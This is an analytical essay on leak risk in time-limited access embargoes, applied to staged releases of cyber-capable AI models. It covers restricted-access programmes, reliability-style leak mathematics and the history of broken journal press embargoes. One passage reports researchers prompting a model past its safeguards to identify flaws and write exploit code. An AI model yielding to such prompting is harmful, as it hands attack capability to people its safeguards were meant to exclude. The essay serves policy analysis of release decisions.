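# Why time-limited access embargoes leak and what that means for staged release of AI models

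## What an access embargo is and what it is meant to buy

An access embargo gives chosen recipients something early and everyone else the same thing later. Scientific journals send papers to reporters a few days before publication. Some statistical offices show ministers an economic figure before the markets see it, and researchers who find a flaw in widely used software usually warn its makers before telling the public. In 2026 AI developers, and then the United States government, began to apply the same arrangement to AI models that are unusually good at breaking into computers. They want software defenders to have such a model first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

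Every access embargo has a holder, who controls something and decides who else may have it early. The people or organisations the holder admits are the recipients. The window is the time between their first access and general release. In the textbook case it closes on a promised date, so recipients know how long they must keep quiet and outsiders know how long they must wait, but AI developers have mostly been vague about that date. There is usually also a penalty for breaking the terms. A reporter who publishes early can lose advance access to later papers, and a company that misuses a restricted model can lose its account.

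A leak is any event that gives the embargoed item to someone the holder had not authorized. Some leaks lead to early publication, in which the leaker makes the item public and plainly ends the embargo. Others lead to quiet use, in which someone exploits the leak and keeps silent. Quiet use shows only in its effects, such as a share price that moves an hour before the news, and the holder may never learn of it.

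### Information, use and copies

When a journal embargoes a paper, it is protecting only information, so a reporter who has read the paper has everything. With an AI model, by contrast, people can learn that it exists, use it, or get a copy, and the harm is very different in each case.

A current AI model consists of its weights, a huge set of numbers that the developer produces by training on text and other data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and pass it on. Developers of the most capable models therefore mostly keep the weights on machines they control and let customers send requests over the internet, an arrangement called structured access.

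Information about a model is the least harmful of the three to leak. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that a draft blog post about the Mythos model leaked through a misconfigured publishing system before Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced it in April 2026. The leak could not be undone, but the draft didn't help anyone find a software flaw, and at worst it encouraged rivals. Information about what a model has *found* is more dangerous, because a description of an unrepaired flaw gives an attacker much of what an attack requires. For many of the flaws found with Mythos, Anthropic at first published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't disclose the details but can later prove the company had them on that day.

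Unauthorized use is worse, though the developer can stop it. Someone who gets into a hosted model without permission, as outsiders did with Mythos, can use its abilities for as long as the access lasts. The developer can check the logs and close the account, but it cannot retrieve the details of flaws or the attack code that the intruder has already taken.

Someone who steals a copy of the model can run it unobserved indefinitely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release policies, accounts for this permanence by applying a one-time penalty to any policy that publishes weights, because nobody can recall copied parameters.

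### GPT-2 and the idea of releasing in stages

Staged release means releasing a model to successively wider groups, or in successively more capable versions. OpenAI gave the first famous example in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February it published only a small version, with 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million on 20 August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. By then, OpenAI had shared the larger versions with some outside research partners, and other people had trained and posted a comparable model.

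Commey treats GPT-2 as the standard case of using time as a policy tool. OpenAI published weights at each stage, so it could not reverse any stage. The restricted models of 2026 are hosted, which matters a good deal for leaks because a developer who regrets a stage can reverse it, as one did in June.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Participants reach the model through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), puts the number of organisations with access at a little over 50, made up of twelve named launch partners and "over 40" others that it did not name. The launch partners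 were Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Fortune (2026) similarly reported named companies and "roughly 40 more organizations", while Platformer gave a lower total, describing an initiative of more than 40 companies in all.

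*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economic study of the programme, dates the launch partners' first use to March, before the public heard that access had begun. According to the study, those left out included companies controlled from China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms already barred, and the independent researchers who look for flaws and sell their reports to software makers. IBM said on 19 May that it had joined. On 2 June the programme expanded to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, a group that Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described as strong in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each new member had to meet security requirements first. By then the programme had about 200 members.

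Glasswing fits the definition of an embargo a little awkwardly, because it had no promised date. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, so everyone else was waiting for a later model with those safeguards.

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that directs officials to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. Developers would give the government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Press reports often describe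 the 30 days as running up to public release, but because the partners come first, there can be two windows in a row before the public gets access. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under its own terms, the final order cannot be read as a licensing requirement.

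Ten days later the government imposed a much less targeted restriction. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the afternoon of 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the US, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

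The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models already on sale could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action, according to an Associated Press story carried in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Whoever was right about the danger, the episode shows that the holder of a hosted model can withdraw it worldwide in an evening.

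Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back for users everywhere on 1 July. For those five days, some customers could use Mythos 5 but nobody could use Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the safer version. Mythos 5 was still not fully restored, because Anthropic was negotiating access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

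Also on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners whose names it had shared with officials. About 20 partners had exclusive access for 13 days, until the administration approved a broad release and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, as Quartz (2026) reported. Federal evaluators tested the model during those days, so the delay provided time for inspection more than for repair. OpenAI complied somewhat reluctantly. It argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were choosing who got access, company by company, without a law authorizing them to do so.

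Restricted releases continued through the autumn in a different form. In August OpenAI set up two levels of approved access under a programme named Daybreak. Blue is for general defensive work, and Red, which came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is for specialists who build and test attacks. The levels differ largely in how often the model refuses requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that on an internal test of requests such as those for exploit chains, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%. Recipients must accept identity checks and monitoring and sign legal attestations, and from September individual members also had to use hardware security keys.

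On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" on its own scale for cyber danger, to a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Paying customers were to get a version without its strongest cyber abilities "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one tier of a larger, three-tier verification programme. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a handful of approved customers, and it planned to extend access to everyone in Daybreak Red over the following weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) adds that Google had started a similar scheme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cyber guardrails.

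In the latest case, at the end of November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards and limited its own employees' use of it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This is not really an embargo, because no customer gets the model early, though the company has given a few outside evaluators access to its models similar to what employees have.

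These later programmes mostly have no fixed end date. Outsiders get GPT-6 Cyber by passing a check, and no date has been set for ending the checks. A restricted tier like this can leak in all the ways an embargo can, and it has to stay secure for longer.

### What the window is for

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the project's purpose as giving defenders "a head start". A head start is time in which defenders have a capability and attackers do not. It may not begin when the access window opens or end when the window closes.

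Commey states the requirement as T_P < min(T_S, τ), where T_P is when the chosen defenders have finished putting protection in place, T_S is when capable attackers first have an adequate equivalent, and τ is the date of public release. Suppose a developer plans a 90-day window and a software maker ships its fixes on day 60. If attackers get a comparable model on day 75, the window has worked for that software. If they get one on day 50, it has failed, and the remaining 40 days only delay access for other defenders.

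Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has confirmed it, reported it to the people who maintain the code, and written and distributed a patch, and users have installed that patch. Anthropic wrote in June that these later steps had become the bottleneck. By then its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Until the patch for a flaw is installed, the finding is also another secret that can leak.

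The attackers' date is when the first of several routes opens to them. They might build their own model, steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train a cheaper model on the restricted model's outputs (distillation), or wait for a rival developer to release something as good. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If each route has a constant chance of opening per unit of time, independently of the others, the rates add up. In Commey's baseline, attackers succeed at an assumed rate of 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of about 12 and a half months. Another route with the same rate would halve that wait.

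Public release is the only date in the inequality that the developer controls, and it doesn't have to give attackers the dangerous capability. Fable 5 was a public model based on this idea, with safeguards blocking that capability, and the approach works only as long as the safeguards do.

A window also has a downside for the defenders it excludes. Commey shows that restriction gives attackers an advantage in access over most defenders exactly when attackers obtain an equivalent faster. They plausibly often do, since a state agency can steal or build what a rural hospital cannot. Commey adds that this does not make immediate release the better policy, because release also arms the many petty attackers who would never have found another route. But a window may be worse than none if its recipients get little done. Commey's analysis, if anything, favors windows, because it leaves out any leakage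 from the selected recipients.

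## How leak risk grows with people, organisations and time

Whether an embargo lasts until its planned end depends on how many recipients it has, how likely each one is to leak, and how long they have to keep quiet. Engineers who study machine reliability have long used a simple formula for this kind of problem, and it applies to embargoes with some changes.

### The basic formula

A recipient's leak rate, h, is its chance of leaking per unit of time, given that it hasn't leaked yet. Cut a period of length t into k short intervals. The chance of a leak in any one of them is about ht/k, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − ht/k)^k. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−ht), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If n recipients have the same rate and leak independently of one another, their chances of keeping quiet multiply,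 and the chance that nothing has leaked by time t is

S(t) = exp(−n h t).

An electrical circuit with its components in a row works the same way, since one broken component stops the current. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, calls this the series model. The system's failure rate is the sum of the components' failure rates, and its chance of survival is the product of their chances of survival.

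Suppose 50 organisations have access and each has a leak rate of 1% a month, or about one leak in eight years. The embargo then has a 0.61 chance of surviving one month and a 0.22 chance of surviving three. The average wait for the first leak is 1/(nh) = 1/(50 × 0.01), or two months. For a 0.9 chance of surviving three months, each organisation's rate must be about 0.07% a month or less, which is roughly one leak in 120 years.

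| Organisations | Chance of surviving 1 month at 1% each | Chance of surviving 3 months at 1% each | Monthly rate each needs for a 0.9 chance over 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.18% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.07% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.02% |

Because n and t affect leak risk only through their product, doubling the number of recipients raises the risk as much as doubling the window. Exposure can therefore be measured in organisation-months. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners for 13 days, the exposure was just under nine organisation-months. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking per month, the chance of no leak would have been 0.92. Project Glasswing, with about 200 members, reaches the same exposure in a day or two.

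### Where the formula goes wrong

Some recipients are more likely to leak than others. Unequal rates still add up, as Auburn University's *Dynamic Models* sets out, so the formula works if h is the average rate. But a few recipients can account for most of the risk. Suppose 45 of the 50 organisations have a leak rate of 0.1% a month and the other five have a rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1%, and the chance of getting through three months without a leak is still 0.22. Dropping the five leaky organisations would raise that chance to 0.87, while dropping five of the careful ones would raise it only to 0.23. Which organisations get access can therefore matter much more than how many do, provided the holder can tell the leaky ones from the careful ones.

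The holder often has to guess the group's total leak rate, and that uncertainty changes the chance of a leak. Suppose the group is equally likely to be tight, with 0.05 leaks a month, or loose, with 0.95. The average is 0.5, as before, but the chance of surviving three months is now 0.46, because a tight group would probably go that long without a leak. A first month without a leak raises the probability that the group is tight from 50% to about 71%.

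The assumption that organisations leak independently is a bigger problem. Fifty organisations may rely on the same contractor or login service, and one break-in there could expose all of them at once. Engineers call this a common cause failure, which Rausand and Lundteigen define in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* as several failures with one shared cause. If the contractor's rate, c, is added to the organisations' own, the total becomes nh + c, and cutting the number of organisations does not reduce c.

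If the 1% already includes the shared risk, however, the basic formula overstates the chance of a first leak. Huseby and Dahl prove in *STK3405*, their University of Oslo lecture notes, that treating the parts of a series system as independent understates its chance of survival when those parts tend to fail together. Suppose half of each organisation's 1% comes from one common contractor. That half then counts once instead of 50 times, and the chance of a month without a leak rises from 0.61 to 0.77, although any leak that does occur is more likely to expose everyone.

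Leak rates also change over time. More employees may learn a secret as the release date approaches, and the reward for leaking may grow, for instance as the partners' findings accumulate. Replacing ht with the sum of the rates over the whole window (an integral, if they change continuously) accounts for this. Suppose 50 organisations each have a leak rate of 0.5% a month for two months and 2% in the third. The chance that none of them leaks in three months is still 0.22, as before. But the chance of reaching the third month without a leak is 0.61, and the chance of then getting through it is only 0.37. A holder who judged the arrangement by its first two months would greatly overestimate its chance of lasting through the third.

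An organisation may contain thousands of people, but its leak risk depends on how many can use or see what is embargoed, which is usually far fewer. By one estimate, thousands of people could use Mythos Preview. If each of the 50 organisations gives access to 100 employees, the 0.07% monthly limit has to cover all 100, so each person could leak no more than about once in 12,000 years of access.

Finally, the formula covers only the time to the first leak. That is usually what matters for a secret or a set of weights, but it matters less for a hosted model, where the developer can cut off an intruder's access.

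### Grimes's model of conspiracies

Nobody has measured how often people leak in general, but there is one well-known attempt to estimate it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes examined whether a conspiracy as large as a faked moon landing could stay secret. He assumed that any leak by any insider exposes a conspiracy, and he estimated a yearly leak rate per person from three exposed scandals: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

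| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes estimated the rates by assuming that each scandal had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it broke. That makes the rate roughly 0.69 divided by the product of the number of people and the number of years. He then applied the lowest of the three rates to other groups. To keep the risk of exposure under 5%, a conspiracy could include at most 2,531 people if it had to last five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century.

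Within three days of the paper's publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that some of the curves for the total chance of exposure rose and then fell. This is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes had applied the leak rate at the end of the period to the whole period for groups that shrink as members die. He agreed, and his *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the faulty equations with the sum of the changing rates over time. The results for groups of constant size, on which his conclusions rested, did not change.

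The correction left another oddity in place. Grimes computed the chance that at least one person leaks in a year and used it as the expected number of leaks in a year. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this caps his group rate at one leak a year, even for groups large enough to expect more. No conspiracy of any size can then reach a 95% chance of exposure in under three years. For the 714,000 employees of eight drug companies he got 3.17 years, whereas adding up the individual rates gives about one year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused nearly the same individual rate in weekly units, so the cap became one leak a week. A somewhat larger group of 886,640 drug company staff then reached 95% in 45 weeks, mostly because of the change of unit. At his lowest individual rate, the cap hardly affects groups of a few thousand.

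The data are a more serious weakness. Martin Robbins objected in the same comment thread that nobody can work out a general rate from three cases when the rate in one is more than 50 times the rate in the others. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

Hagen (2022) gives the fullest criticism in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, arguing that Grimes sampled only conspiracies that failed and counted whole workforces instead of the people who knew. Grimes concedes that the sampling may raise his rates. He intended the head counts to lower them, and they do so by a lot. Only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the FBI scandal, and using 28 instead of Grimes's 500 would make the rate about 18 times higher. Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith that the people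 who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators, but thinks this goes a little too far because they did work inside the institutions.

Hagen's argument from the Tuskegee study is less convincing. The study ran for 40 years, though Grimes counted only the 25 after penicillin had, in his view, made withholding treatment indefensible. Hagen takes the study as proof that conspiracies of several thousand people can last for decades, and concludes that Grimes's model must be wrong. But at Grimes's lowest leak rate, a constant group of 6,700 people has about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so one such case isn't very surprising.

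Hagen points out that a leak often fails to expose a scandal. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also raised alarms before Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Grimes measured the rate at which the public came to believe in a scandal, and people had been leaking before that. Those earlier leaks are the main concern for a dangerous AI model, because an attacker with a working login can use the model whether or not the public believes there was a leak.

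Grimes's rates don't transfer well to embargoes. Conspirators usually have strong reasons to keep quiet, while an embargo's recipients may have little to lose, and an embargo only has to last weeks or months. Even taken at face value, the rates are too far apart to guide a decision. If 5,000 people use a restricted model for three months, the lowest rate gives a 99.5% chance of no leak and the highest gives 74%.

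### Estimating a rate from records

A better way to estimate the leak rate is to divide the number of leaks in similar embargoes by the exposure. Three leaks among 50 organisations over six months, or 300 organisation-months, give a rate of 1% per organisation per month. For press embargoes, the natural unit might be one paper sent to one reporter. The unit has to match the later calculation, since a rate per embargo is little use for predicting leaks from an embargo ten times as long.

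If there were no leaks, dividing leaks by exposure gives a rate of zero, which is too optimistic. The usual remedy is the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If something has not happened in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The rule follows from the survival formula. With exposure E and leak rate h, the chance of no leaks is exp(−hE), which falls to 5% when hE is about 3.

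If an embargo held for six months with 50 organisations, the upper limit on the leak rate per organisation is therefore 3/300, or 1% a month. At that rate, a three-month embargo of the same size would probably fail. Lowering the limit to the 0.07% in the earlier example would take about seven years without a leak from the same 50 organisations. No restricted AI release has run for nearly that long.

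But the upper limit is a worst case, and using it as a forecast can mislead. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate when nothing has happened. For the same 300 clean organisation-months, that gives a leak risk of 0.13% per organisation per month, and a 0.82 chance that the embargo survives three months, instead of 0.22. They also warn that combining several worst cases compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also argues against using cautious bounds in later calculations, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. For a new AI embargo, that mostly means the records of older kinds of embargo.

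### Embargoes that held and leaks nobody saw

Those records have two biases. The first is that nobody counts the embargoes that held. Leaks make news, but a company that shares something early without incident has no reason to report it. Grimes's sample is an extreme case, with three scandals and no secrets that were kept. Collecting more leaks from newspapers does not help, because the exposure that produced them remains unknown. Guessing that exposure from the reported cases gives a leak rate that is too high.

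The other bias makes the estimated rate too low, because quiet leaks go unseen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading that a drug had no serious side effects to check how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a burglary survey. If 99% of a city's residents respond and none report a burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but if only 10% respond, the same result is much weaker evidence. With embargoes, the people who know of a quiet leak are often the ones exploiting it, so they are the least likely to report it.

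Both corrections can be large. Three leaks in 300 organisation-months gives a rate of 1% a month. If there were another 900 unrecorded organisation-months without a leak, the true rate is 0.25%. If the records are complete but only one leak in four was detected, it is 4%. Under the same detection rate, the rule of three's upper limit for 300 organisation-months with no known leaks also rises from 1% to 4%. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. Early publication is hard to miss, so the main difficulty there is finding out how many embargoes held. Quiet use is harder to detect, so the number of leaks remains uncertain even with a complete list of embargoes.

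## Recipients who publish early under journal press embargoes

Scientific journals run access embargoes every week, with thousands of recipients and a fixed end, so their record is a good place to look for a leak rate. Newspaper science editors began demanding advance copies of difficult papers in the 1920s, and by the 1950s most elite journals were supplying them, according to Cartwright's Physics World article *Mind the hack*.

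Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, describes the journal's current embargo process in *Information for press and public information officers*. Soon after Nature accepts a paper, the press office tells the authors' universities and funders that it is coming. About a week before publication, registered reporters get a press release and can read the full paper on a password-protected site. They may interview the authors and write their stories, but they promise not to publish before a stated hour. Reporters usually also show the paper to an editor and an outside expert, as the science journalist Cutts (2026) explains in *What is research journal embargo?* These people see the paper without having promised the journal anything.

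Science, the other big general journal, was emailing about 5,400 journalists a week when Cartwright wrote. Its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), also runs EurekAlert!, the main service for distributing research news. About 12,000 reporters were registered there in 2016, according to a column by Faye Flam in the Valley News. *An open dataset of EurekAlert! press releases for science communication research* (Zhang, Dudek and colleagues, 2025) presents records of 566,566 releases from the site, many of which were never embargoed. EurekAlert! accepts embargoed material up to two weeks in advance, but Science and its sister journals allow only four days.

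No law obliges reporters to wait, so the journal relies largely on the threat of cutting off later papers.

Authors face a different restraint, known as the Ingelfinger rule. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that the journal would refuse any study that had already appeared elsewhere, including in the popular press. Other major journals adopted versions of the rule. It keeps reporters from getting around an embargo by phoning the scientist, because authors who talk risk losing the publication itself. Leifert (2002), in *Who Broke the Embargo?*, complained that some scientists turned down press conferences merely because they might one day send a paper to Nature or Science. Leifert handled press for the American Geophysical Union, which publishes its journals without embargoes. Nature now has looser rules, which let authors post early versions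 of their papers online and answer reporters' questions about them, but it strongly discourages them from seeking coverage.

### How the embargoes break

Embargo Watch, a blog by the medical journalist Ivan Oransky, is the fullest public record of embargo breaks. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Upshot of Embargoes* (2010) reported that he started it in February 2010, while executive editor of Reuters Health, to track who was breaking embargoes and whether embargoes helped the public.

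Deliberate scoops are hard to document because editors seldom admit to them. The biggest example is probably the human genome. Nature and Science were due to publish the first analyses of it on Monday 12 February 2001. As extra precautions, the journals gave access only to selected journalists, put the papers behind passwords and issued strongly worded threats. Despite these precautions, newspapers ran the story over the weekend and the embargo collapsed on Sunday afternoon, according to *The genome has landed* (Moore, 2001). Some of those reporters may have had other sources.

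Other stories leak through people who never agreed to an embargo. In June 2000, Science was about to publish a paper by Michael Malin and Ken Edgett reporting signs of liquid water on Mars in images from an orbiting spacecraft. NASA had briefed the White House, and late on Monday 19 June a website called NASA Watch ran a short item about the briefing. NASA Watch's *That Time NASAWatch Scooped The Water On Mars Story* quotes an account from Science that describes the item as accurate but vague. By Wednesday the BBC and USA Today had the story. On Thursday morning Science released the paper and NASA held its press conference, about a week ahead of schedule.

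Science's *Mars Press Conference* (2000), the notice announcing the change, explained that the journal normally sent papers to reporters a week before publication. The issue was dated 30 June, so the story was out before most reporters would have received the paper. This could happen without anyone on the mailing list breaking a promise, so stiffer penalties for reporters would have made no difference.

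The restraint on authors also made the leaked stories worse. David Whitehouse, then science editor of BBC News Online, could not check his report with the scientists, and he wrote that brackish water seemed to be seeping from the Martian surface. The pictures showed only the remains of springs that could have been two million years old. Another Mars paper by Malin and Edgett, about ancient lakes, also came out early because of a broken embargo, according to Scientific American's *A Water World on Mars?*

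In 1989 the University of Utah invited reporters to a press conference about cold fusion, a supposed way of producing nuclear fusion at room temperature. One of the scientists, Martin Fleischmann, unwittingly gave details to a Financial Times reporter beforehand, and the newspaper published the story a day early.

People can easily blame the wrong person for a leak. In 1996 word got out that NASA scientists thought they had found traces of life in a Martian meteorite, again before Science could publish. The trade paper Space News broke the story. The Space Review points out that Space News had already closed that issue when the prostitute blamed in a popular account heard the news. In that account, which Flam repeats, a presidential adviser told her and she then contacted the tabloids. Many others knew, including the nine members of the research team and five senior editors at Science.

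An author's own institution can end an embargo by mistake. In March 2020 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) lifted its embargo on a paper about how young children think about other people's thoughts, because the Max Planck institute where the paper's lead contact worked had posted a press release days early. University press offices know about papers before reporters do and have their own reasons to want publicity.

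For about four weeks a year, some countries have changed their clocks for summer or winter and others haven't, so an embargo set in US Eastern time can seem to end an hour early or late. Oransky wrote in March 2020 that even people who think about embargoes a lot forget this, and gave a message from EurekAlert! as his example. In a simpler slip, Philipp Hummel, an editor at the German newspaper Die Welt, accidentally hit "publish" too soon in July 2016, after using EurekAlert! for six years without a break.

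A much more serious breach followed on 9 September 2016, when someone broke into EurekAlert! and took users' names and passwords. Two days later the intruder offered Hummel embargoed material over Twitter, wrongly believing that the site had blocked him. Hummel was on 90 days' probation, and he reported the offer, as Vence recounts in *AAAS Press Release Repository Hacked*. While AAAS was preparing to reset every password, the intruder posted two embargoed press releases, and on 13 September AAAS took the site offline.

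One of the exposed releases, from the University of Montreal, linked watching a lot of television in early childhood to being bullied later on. That finding had little value as a secret, but EurekAlert! also carried material from the New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association, according to SC Magazine's *EurekAlert news service attacked*, and unpublished trial results can move share prices. The intruder published two releases on Twitter, but the stolen passwords may have given them access to the rest of the embargoed material for up to four days.

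### What the penalty deters

Losing access is a mild punishment, and embargo holders apply it unevenly. In November 2007 the New York Times broke a World Health Organization (WHO) embargo by reporting that measles deaths in Africa had fallen by 91% in six years. The WHO dropped the newspaper from its mailing list for two weeks and told other journalists by email. In *Embargoes, the NY Times, and the WHO*, Oransky thought the penalty was probably apt but was struck by the public shaming.

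About a week after the Times story, while the suspension was still running, the WHO had to lift another embargo early, on a story about children's medicines. Oransky found two outlets that seemed to have broken it, Voice of America and Matangi Tonga, and titled his report *WHO media sanctions have little effect*. The Tongan story appeared about 20 hours early, if its time stamp was right. The suspension, though recent and well publicized, didn't stop breaks altogether. But we can't tell from one episode how many breaks there would have been without it, and both outlets may have made honest mistakes.

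Organizations can respond differently to the same embargo break. Reuters reported early on two studies from a 2019 cardiology meeting and said it had done so inadvertently. The American College of Cardiology, which ran the meeting, barred Reuters reporters from the next one, but the New England Journal of Medicine, which published the papers, imposed no sanction.

Whitehouse told Cartwright that he wouldn't normally break an embargo he had accepted, but "if it was a humdinger of a story, you would". He would argue about it later, and point out that a journal that stopped sending papers to the BBC would suffer more than the BBC would.

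His reasoning fits a simple model. Let G be what a reporter gains by publishing first, p the chance of punishment, and L what the punishment costs. A reporter who cares only about these things waits as long as

G < pL.

Suppose access is worth v a week, and the reporter values each week at 99% of the one before. The reporter then loses v(0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 99v from a permanent ban, but just under 2v from a two-week suspension. If punishment is certain, a scoop worth ten weeks of access is worth publishing early when the penalty is a two-week suspension, but not when it is a permanent ban. A scoop worth more than 99 weeks of access is worth publishing early even then. The threat of a permanent ban also isn't very believable if the journal needs the BBC more than the BBC needs the journal.

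The penalty also stops deterring a journalist once it has been applied in full. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, described Jonathan Leake as a "serial embargo breaker" and said every journal it knew of had struck him off. Because he no longer received embargoed material, he had no agreement to honour or access to lose, and he could publish whatever he learned elsewhere. Exclusion can also affect reporters who did not use embargoed material, as in 2002, when the Journal of the American Medical Association blacklisted Pat Anstett over a story she had reported independently about a forthcoming study.

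A reporter's good record on ordinary papers is weak evidence of what the same reporter would do with an extraordinary one. Most papers have a small G, so it is easy to wait for the embargo to lift. Waiting in those cases shows that pL is larger than a small G, but not how much larger.

### How often it happens

No one seems to have published the share of embargoed papers whose embargoes were broken. The closest thing is Leifert's remark in 2002 that broken embargoes set off recriminations on the website of the US National Association of Science Writers "several times a year". An upper limit can be estimated by assuming that "several" means at most ten, that Nature and Science together sent out at least 1,000 papers a year (about ten from each weekly issue), and that science writers noticed every break. On those assumptions, at most 1% of papers came out early. If each paper went to 5,400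 reporters, there were at most about two breaks for every million copies sent.

That limit is uncertain, particularly because the journals help decide what counts as a break. After a year of running Embargo Watch, Oransky (2011) complained in *Embargoes* that journals go to great lengths to avoid lifting an embargo, for instance by arguing that a story didn't name the journal or was too vague about the results. A count of lifted embargoes would miss those cases. But Leifert's figure may include stories like the one about Mars, where no recipient broke a promise. The half-million EurekAlert! releases don't help, because nobody has counted how many of their embargoes were broken.

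Even an accurate average could hide a much higher leak rate among sensational papers. Suppose ten of the 1,000 papers are sensational and account for five of the ten breaks. The overall rate is still 1%, but half of the sensational papers leak, compared with about one in 200 of the rest. The real split is unknown. The genome and the two Mars papers suggest that it is uneven, though famous papers also attract more attention when they leak. Less sensational papers leak too. In April 2021, the Guardian published early on a study of mantis shrimp larvae.

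### Why most reporters wait

Defenders of the embargo system can fairly say that it mostly works. Cartwright, who covers its critics at length, still calls major breaks rare. Oransky complied with embargoes even though he wrote in 2007 that he hated them.

Much of this is because reporters deal with the journals repeatedly. A science reporter needs next week's papers as well as this week's, so breaking an embargo for even a valuable story risks years of future access. The journals also share penalties to some extent. A reporter who loses access to EurekAlert! loses material from hundreds of institutions at once, and Leake's experience shows that exclusion from one list can spread to the others. Cutts adds that breaking an embargo damages a reporter's reputation. Penalties can also vary in severity, so an honest mistake need not exclude a reliable reporter. AAAS took Hummel's six years without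 a violation into account when it put him on probation instead of blocking him.

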